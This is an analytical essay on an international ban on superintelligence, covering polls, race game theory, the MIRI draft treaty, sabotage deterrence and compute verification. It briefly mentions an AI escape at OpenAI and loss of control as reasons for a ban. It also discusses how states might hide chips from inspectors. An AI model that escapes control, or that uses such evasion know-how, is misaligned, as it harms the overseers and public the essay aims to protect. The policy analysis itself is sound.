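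Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects to holding superintelligence back. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) he proposed giving it to everyone, so that individuals could direct it towards their own aims without a central authority controlling it. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a few people will monopolise AI, but wide distribution would make matters worse if, as some fear, nobody can direct superintelligence.

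### What the public wants

Polls in both countries have found majority support for prohibition. YouGov conducted the first survey below for the AI Policy Institute and the second for ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the third.

| Poll | Sample | Proposition | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 American voters | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
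| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | The law should ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built | 64% |

Samples of this size have a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the majorities, but the wording might partly explain them. All three organisations favour tighter control of AI, and none of these propositions mentions a drawback, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Support for the third combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe, so it can't show majority support for the permanent ban in the American bill.

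All three polls also predate the 2026 break-ins, which may have increased support. But people can worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with losing control of it. Fortune mentions a recent poll that found Americans had become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The surveys also don't measure how much people care. A voter may tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and then choose a candidate because of rents or hospital waiting times.

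## Getting rival states and companies to agree

Castro's objection that an American ban would give China the lead applies to any national ban. A country that stops gives up any benefits of more advanced AI, and it remains in danger as long as anyone else continues. Each state therefore seems to do better by continuing, whatever the others do.

Supporters of a halt accept much of this. PauseAI, which campaigns for one, doesn't expect countries or companies to stop for long while their competitors train new models, so it wants the pause to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

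### When stopping pays

Suppose two states each choose whether to stop or race. Each state's outcome gets a score from 0, for a catastrophe that kills everyone, to 100, for being the only state that controls a superintelligence. A state gets 10 if its rival controls one instead. If both stop, each gets 60, because they stay independent and still have tool AI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the argument depends on.

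If the winner is certain to keep control, the scores are:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 60, B 60 | A 10, B 100 |
| **A races** | A 100, B 10 | A 55, B 55 |

A does better by racing if B stops (100 rather than 60), and also if B races (55 rather than 10). The same is true for B. So both race and get 55 each, although each would get 60 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

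Now suppose the winner has only a 20% chance of keeping control, and everyone gets 0 if it fails. Every score that involves a race falls to a fifth of what it was:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 60, B 60 | A 2, B 20 |
| **A races** | A 20, B 2 | A 11, B 11 |

If B stops, A should now stop too, since 60 is better than 20. But if B races, A still does slightly better by racing, because it values a small chance of winning more than none. So two governments that both understood the danger could keep racing because each expected the other to.

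How much trust they need depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. With these scores, stopping is the better choice if each side is at least this confident that the other will stop:

| Chance that the winner keeps control | Confidence needed that the other side will stop |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 69% |
| Above 60% | No amount is enough |

A government that took Aguirre's view of control would need very little reassurance that its rival had stopped. One that thought it had even odds of keeping control would want good evidence, and one that was confident of keeping control would race regardless. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" fits the first set of scores. If American leaders believed the first set and Chinese leaders believed the second, the Americans would race, and the Chinese would race too, to keep their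 small chance.

Stopping can be the best choice even against a rival that races, but only if competition makes the winner much more careless. Suppose a state racing alone would have a 20% chance of keeping control, while two states racing each other would have a 3% chance. State A's payoff would then be 2 if it stopped and 1.65 if it raced.

That result depends on A preferring a rival's victory to a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

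### More rivals, and what they know

The two-state tables treat the risk of losing control as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk depends on how much safety the competitors choose. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

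A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If one of *n* equally careful teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
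2. It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more likely to fail if it does. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until further cuts would lose them as much as they gain, which leaves safety at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, they take every precaution. With five hostile teams (*n* = 5, *e* = 1) and μ = 2, safety settles at 2/5 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

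The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three levels of knowledge. It uses μ = 2 throughout, so the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
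| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding rivals makes a disaster more likely in every row here. There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. A larger field then makes a highly skilled winner more likely, and such a team has less reason to take risks. Disaster is less likely when rivals are friendlier, and merging teams usually helps, which supports the idea of a joint project.

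Competing teams take more risks, on average, when they know each other's progress. A leading team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind will take fewer precautions, and the second effect is larger. This is a problem for treaty negotiators because the gradual plan that Scher and colleagues propose begins with transparency and only later restricts development. If the United States and China opened their laboratories to each other and discovered that they were level, the race might become more dangerous before it ended.

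I don't think negotiators should put much weight on the exact percentages, because the teams in the model can't agree to stop, and they make one choice instead of reacting to each other over years.

Transparency also builds the trust between states that the earlier tables list as necessary. Governments should agree on the limits before or when inspections begin, so that whatever inspectors reveal comes with an obligation to stop.

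### A coalition led by the United States and China

Incentives work by changing the scores. In the first table, a state that races while its rival stops gets 100. Suppose other states have a probability *q* of discovering and disabling its project, after which sanctions leave it with 40. Its expected score from racing is then 100 − 60*q*. Stopping gives it 60, so it does better by stopping if *q* is above two-thirds. If shared benefits raise the value of stopping to 70, *q* only has to be above one-half. Rewards and penalties can therefore substitute for each other, and together they can stop a race even between governments that expect to control superintelligence.

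In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The council would make its own decisions by consensus and could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement can work without these two states and a small council can act quickly. Other states could join the agreement without getting a seat on the council.

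According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by members that did. In an essay on states that refuse to join, MIRI lists what the coalition could offer and threaten:

- **Offers:** use of the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial AI, technical help for poorer countries, and a start-up period in which the founders pay for most of the monitoring.
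- **Threats:** no access to AI chips or the machines that make them, import bans on AI services from outside the coalition, trade sanctions, and visa bans.

The import bans are meant to protect companies inside the coalition. Otherwise a firm in a country without the rules could undercut their prices, and they would lobby their governments to leave the coalition.

Researchers could also move abroad, and even a handful might make a difference to a small country's programme. Coalition members would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and citizens who did so abroad would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, so a rogue state would have to offer more to recruit them.

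MIRI wants at least as many states to comply with its proposed agreement as comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even that remarkable achievement might not be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the purpose of their agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

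The best reply is that, although North Korea has its own uranium, no country outside the present supply chain could make a competitive AI chip if the United States, China and their allies all refused to help. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete. This argument is convincing for North Korea but much less so for a rich country that already has large data centres. MIRI accepts that such countries have to be in the coalition.

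Old enemies have often become allies. MIRI's *The Coalition* points out that Britain and France fought together against Russia 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars, and that China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. However, both alliances faced an army that people could see. The Chinese example is also a warning, since the two parties clashed during the alliance and returned to civil war after Japan's defeat.

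### Phase 1 and the sharing of benefits

Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* relies less on the two largest powers and more on a new institution. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti describes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would track the world's computing power and check that each country was licensing its developers properly. Countries would also monitor one another. Members would receive benefits, and violators would face sanctions.

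Miotti thinks the agreement will last only if few actors have dangerous AI, because a government that sees other countries getting ahead will ask why it is still restraining itself. He also argues that the alternative to cooperation is war between nuclear powers, because a country that wanted to prevent superintelligence without an agreement would have to force the others to stop.

His precedents are the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. The last two are weaker than they sound. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because the convention has no inspectors. Cloning a person offers a government very little, and any benefit would take about 18 years to arrive, whereas an AI that speeds up weapons research would be useful within days.

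Some proposals would have rivals build advanced AI together, so that none of them has to fear the others' success. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. One, which Miotti helped to write, would reserve all training above 10^24 operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Another would reserve training between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and prohibit anything larger. In the race model, a joint project replaces several teams with one. But the partners would have to agree on who could use the results, and a joint laboratory could lose control of its AI just as a national one could.

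Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if a network of national AI safety institutes audited them, and the institutes could order a pause when the risk was too high. More governments might sign this treaty, since nobody would have to give anything up in advance. But it would protect them less, because auditors would have to recognise a dangerous model, and the British institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

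A promise to share benefits is hard to believe if the benefits don't exist yet. A country that had just built something worth trillions of dollars would have a strong incentive to reinterpret what it had agreed to. Benefits that a coalition can deliver now, such as chips, cloud computing and medical AI, are a better basis for a deal, and the coalition can also withdraw them.

### Export controls as a lever

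The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Under the MIRI plan, similar controls would apply to countries outside the coalition, and China would help enforce them. Washington would therefore have to switch from restricting its main rival's access to supplying China with chips under supervision.

Exchanging chips for a Chinese commitment might be a good trade for both countries. China can't yet make the best chips in large numbers, and the United States wants assurance that Chinese developers won't overtake it. But the offer loses value as Chinese manufacturers improve, and export controls give them a captive market and a reason to hurry. A government that wants this trade should therefore offer it early, while China still needs the chips.

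### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a moratorium would hold. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which includes inspections and the threat of force.

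Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's superintelligence endangers a state whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so the state has a motive to disable the project first. In terms of the earlier tables, a state that expects a score of 2 or 10 would rather sabotage the race than lose it. States have little reason to start the race if they all know their rivals would sabotage it.

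Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what it is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training runs, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

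They consider defence impractical. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. To make the standoff safer, they suggest that states tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

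This plan is attractive mainly because it needs no treaty, but its stability depends on each side knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* objects that people will probably recognise only in hindsight the point at which AI became decisive, which gives each side a reason to strike early. AI might go from helping researchers to replacing them inside an ordinary data centre, with no new building for a satellite to photograph. An attack that comes a week late may also achieve nothing, because a finished model can be copied.

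Sabotage also tends to delay projects without ending them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later had many more than before. A state relying on sabotage would therefore have to stop each new attempt by its rival.

*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would have many states make the threat, and would add an international organisation that concentrates most frontier computing in a few secure sites. States could respond to violations with measures ranging from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, one state intervening alone. This would make it harder for a single power, or the organisation itself, to dominate the rest, but it would also make a mistaken attack more likely. If each of ten states independently had a 5% chance of misreading the evidence and striking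 in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken strike that year would be about 40%.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable, as a model for keeping data centres exposed to sabotage. The United States left that treaty in 2002. Deterrence therefore needs agreements too, and these can fail like any others. Deterrence seems most useful as support for a prohibition. If racing is likely to lead to sabotage, a treaty with inspections becomes an easier way for both sides to get the same safety.

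### Would the plan work in China?

Most of this analysis treats a state as a single player with one set of interests. In 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research hosted a contest to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One entry examined how the plan's first phase would fare in Chinese politics and identified four assumptions that might fail there.

| Assumption | How it could fail in China | Case | Remedy |
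|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators are independent | Officials or favoured companies press them to overlook violations | Attempts in the early 2000s to regulate electricity independently | Require competence and openness to inspectors, as in China's civil nuclear industry |
| Local governments carry out national rules | A province protects a laboratory that brings growth and prestige | Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors | Central inspection teams, and international "technical support" that also lets outsiders observe |
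| Companies police themselves | A laboratory trains several models below the limit on unregistered chips, then merges them | The retailer Pinduoduo's apps exploited security holes to collect users' data | Monitoring built into chips, and the Communist Party committees inside companies |
| The state's interests stay the same | China leaves once it can make its own advanced chips | States that left treaties when the balance of power changed | Penalties for leaving, access to chips, prestigious roles in joint projects, and early promises to share benefits |

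The pollution case is the most instructive because it includes a solution. Local officials cheated until Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed them. By offering local authorities equipment and training, a treaty could provide for the same kind of inspections without accusing anyone.

The study also cites the cancelled stock market listing of Ant Group as evidence that Chinese regulators lack independence. That is fair, but the case also shows how much power the Chinese government has over companies. In November 2020, the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before trading was due to start. A government with that much power can also stop a training run. It is uncertain whether its leaders would want to, but the study agrees that if they did, a one-party state might enforce a treaty unusually well.

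Other countries would also struggle with similar tests. In the United States, Boeing employees certified much of the company's own aircraft, states compete for data centres, and presidents have withdrawn from several treaties. The study suggests that the US government and the leading American laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to agreement than the Chinese government.

The author is right to worry most about the fourth assumption. Inspectors can catch a province or a company that cheats, but they have little power over a national government that has decided to leave. *A Narrow Path* deals with this risk only in Phase 1, after the first controls are in place, but the original agreement needs to include incentives to stay. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, but a state that is leaving in order to race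 probably won't cooperate.

### What governments did in 2026

American policy in 2026 mostly followed Trump's view of superintelligence as a prize to win. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees said American companies' growing use of Chinese models was a security risk and recommended barring those models from federal contract work, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

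China has been more willing to talk about international institutions. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. But China is also protecting its own technology. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls would not limit what Chinese developers may build at home.

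There is a small precedent for agreement between the United States and China. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a much easier promise to make than a halt to advanced AI development, because neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

Other governments and institutions went further in the last months of 2026, though none of their initiatives would oblige anyone to stop:

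- **The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security**, 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
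- **The UN Secretary-General's appeal**, 23 November. António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.
- **The Manchester Compact**, 30 November. The agreement that Burnham hopes to reach through the G20 would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

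The Paris Call is the only one of these proposals that anyone has signed, but the two countries that matter most have not signed it. The Manchester Compact has a better forum in the G20, which includes both countries, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. Guterres's deadline is ambitious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force, even though its negotiators had a clearer idea of what they were regulating.

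Shared incident reports would still be worth having. The payoff tables suggest that governments will stop only if they think control is unlikely, and detailed accounts of escapes like the one at OpenAI are among the few things that could persuade a sceptical government of this. Such reports also avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in sharing information, because they describe failures of control without revealing how close a developer is to winning.

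### Agreements among companies

Companies face much the same choice as states. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers did not ask their employers to stop first. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to *AI leaders beg* from Axios.

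Competition law is one obstacle to the leading companies agreeing among themselves, without a treaty, to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay better products looks like a classic example. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

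The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement from public statements. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This doctrine dates from a 1961 Supreme Court case about railways and lorry firms. A private deal to delay models would be much riskier legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and a court could reject the same argument from AI companies.

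Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Both could be right, because rivals can usually share test methods and accident reports with little legal risk, but agreeing to limit the size or timing of new models is riskier. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer doesn't prevent customers from suing.

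Caution about an antitrust exemption is reasonable. A few companies that could legally agree to slow down could also agree to raise prices or keep out newcomers, and outsiders would have trouble telling which they were doing. A voluntary pact also would not bind Chinese developers or an American company that stayed out. A law that imposes the same limit on every developer avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring with each other. Lobbying for such a law is therefore safer and more useful than a private agreement for companies that sincerely want to slow down.

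## Checking compliance and responding to violations

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it had stopped, so an agreement between them needs checks that work even if both try to cheat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing chips, and stopping the owners of monitored chips from misusing them. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerns monitored chips, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

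### From the factory to the data centre

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track every AI chip made after the MIRI agreement takes effect. Tracking would start at the plants that make the memory and processors and continue through those that join, test and assemble them. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track its output. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, where they could weigh any lorry large enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-ray it.

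The seller would have to announce the shipment 14 days ahead and get approval from the agreement's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the transfer. The buyer's government would then add the chips to a national register that lists their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. Governments would have 120 days to file their first register and would update it at least every 90 days.

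Any cluster above the agreement's size limit must be in a declared site that inspectors can reach from an international airport within 12 hours. A large data centre can stay where it is, under the same owner. Someone with 50 chips in a basement might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. On site, inspectors count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the flow of power and data. Broken chips count as working until officials certify that they have been destroyed.

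Most of this is ordinary inspection work. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. But chips are poorly tracked today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power. At 40% utilisation, that many chips in one place could pass MIRI's training limit in about an hour and Aguirre's in six weeks.

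The United States imposed those controls, and the Chinese government has had little reason to enforce them. An agreement that China had signed should control new chips better, but the chips already smuggled into China would still be there, held by people with practice at hiding them.

### Evidence of what the chips computed

Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a banned model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split between training and running models among the things inspectors could check now or in the near future. One crude method is for inspectors to connect the chips with slow cables, because chips exchange much more data during training. However, Prime Intellect has already trained a model on chips spread across three continents, and much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to running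 the model to produce attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers.

A more precise method uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who changes the file gets a different hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe how inspectors could use hashes without reading a company's secrets:

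1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre calculate hashes of the traffic and give them to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the original records.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the company enters the matching records into a secure computer.
4. That computer checks the records, partly by repeating the calculations, and reports only whether the work was allowed.

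The company can't prepare, because it doesn't know which records the inspectors will choose. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that such records could tie each run of a model to specific hardware and a specific time, so inspectors could also check that a site used only approved models.

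Work that the company never records is a harder problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests three remedies, any one of which might be enough: accounting for more than 95% of a site's computation, wiping its memory every few minutes, or recalculating outputs so precisely that almost no secret data could leave in them. According to the essay, no known prototype met these standards. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic engineering questions, such as whether a split optical signal needs amplifying and whether factories could make enough of the devices in time.

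Estimates of when verification could be ready are fairly optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects it to take a few years of serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years in a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, which imagines a verified deal between the United States and China. Money is not the main obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first round of hardware for that plan would cost less than $10 billion and that later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

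### Controls inside the chip

A chip could also enforce the rules itself. It might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, limit its own speed, or let an authority disable it remotely. It could also help prove its location by answering a coded question from a trusted computer, which times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

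These controls are further from ready than the records. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still relied on a 2024 estimate that controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Owners can also decline to install new software on existing chips. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring therefore starts with people on site. If they can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch those chips off.

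| Check | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Usable now | Miss smuggled and resold chips |
| National registers | Simple to create, but no international one exists | Depend on honest declarations |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Established in the nuclear industry | Work only at known sites |
| Switching chips off | Usable now | Gives up the benefits of legal AI |
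| Slow cables between chips | Usable now, with limited assurance | Some training needs little data exchange |
| Hashes and repeated calculations | Needs research and pilot projects | Can miss work that nobody recorded |
| Controls in the chip | Needs research; existing chips are not secure enough | A state may break them |

An agreement could start with the verification methods that already work, but it would be more intrusive and leave more chips idle than its supporters would like.

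### Finding a hidden data centre

The main clues to an undeclared site are its cooling equipment and electricity use. The table's deadlines and training times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume somewhat faster training than the calculations above. Most of the clues come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the power figure for the largest site comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

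| H100s | What outsiders might notice | MIRI's target for finding it | Time to complete a banned training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A power draw of about 130 megawatts | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Day 100 | 117 days |
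| 16 | Almost nothing | Year 2 | 2 years |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls before or around the time the cluster could finish a banned run. These deadlines are targets, and they assume that governments have mapped the larger sites before the agreement starts. The draft is also inconsistent about the smallest clusters, because its main text gives governments only 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips.

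Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody tried to hide them. They rely on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a state that worked hard to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

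Investigators can use sales records to estimate roughly how large a secret project could be. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project has published the most specific forecast. A reader's comment under its follow-up post, *Plan A*, quotes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments do their jobs well. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a project with a hidden share of 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

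The world's stock of chips is growing so quickly that even a small share is large, so a decade is less reassuring than it sounds. The same reader estimates that the median hidden project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for any later detection. That is enough to reach Aguirre's cap in under three weeks. The project would be slow only compared with legal developers, which would have far more chips and keep advancing under Plan A. Under a prohibition, those developers would have stopped, so the hidden project could take the lead. The estimate should therefore reassure MIRI less than it reassures the AI Futures Project.

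These estimates concern how much a state could hide. They give no probability that investigators would find a secret project within, say, two years.

### Several imperfect checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that another may still catch a cheater who gets past one. This protection depends heavily on how independent the layers are.

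Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators have four ways to notice a secret data centre in its first year. Half of secret projects are careless, and the other half belong to a skilled intelligence service that has planned for every check.

| Check | Average chance of success | Against a careless project | Against a careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | 50% | 90% | 10% |
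| Informants | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Electricity use | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Satellite images | 20% | 30% | 10% |

If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%. At least one therefore succeeds about 83% of the time, even though no single check succeeds more than half the time.

But here the failures are correlated, because the skill that helps a project evade one check also helps it evade the others. A careless project gets caught 99% of the time and a careful one only 34% (1 − 0.9^4), for an average of 67%. The average is also misleading, since a government planning to build superintelligence in secret would presumably be careful. In the earlier penalties example, the chance of catching and disabling a cheat had to exceed two-thirds to deter a state that was confident of controlling superintelligence, so a 34% chance would not deter it.

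More time helps investigators only a little, because whatever hid the careful project in the first year will probably still hide it in the second. If each year instead gave them an independent 34% chance of finding it, they would have an 88% chance of finding it within five years. Adding a check that fails for different reasons, such as an engineer on the project who gets scared and reports it, would be more useful than adding time.

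### Limits on research

The MIRI agreement restricts research so that better methods don't undo its cap on training. Its inspections also depend on this restriction, as the table of cluster sizes shows. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100s today. If methods improve threefold a year, the same run will need about 1,100 chips after two years and 123 after four. A satellite can recognise the first site, but the last would almost fit in a shipping container. If methods keep improving, even the best inspectors will eventually be unable to find the sites.

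The restrictions would cover research on better training methods, more efficient chips, new approaches to AI, advances in chip manufacturing, and ways to train AI outside monitored sites or evade the limits. An international office would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it. Publishing, funding or teaching banned research would be illegal. Work on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

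Enforcing restrictions on AI research is much harder than counting chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. A group with so few chips wouldn't appear on MIRI's register. Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which only help with verification. For secret projects, he favours intelligence work and whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, he prefers software that reads their code and alerts a person only if it finds something suspicious.

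Inspectors could also look for methods developed in secret. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret research group would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster, where inspectors would be present. If a training run there used an unfamiliar method, someone would have to explain where it came from.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10,000 chips to 123 would take at least 40 years instead of four. That is probably too hopeful, because the first researchers to leave a field aren't necessarily its best, and Scher notes that once AI can do most AI research, a secret project needs only chips.

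Many scientists would object to the ban on principle. Scher and colleagues say they aren't happy about it either, but consider it necessary if the aim is to stop superintelligence. They point to American law, which has treated nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government has never fully tested that rule in court. In 1979 it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others printed similar material.

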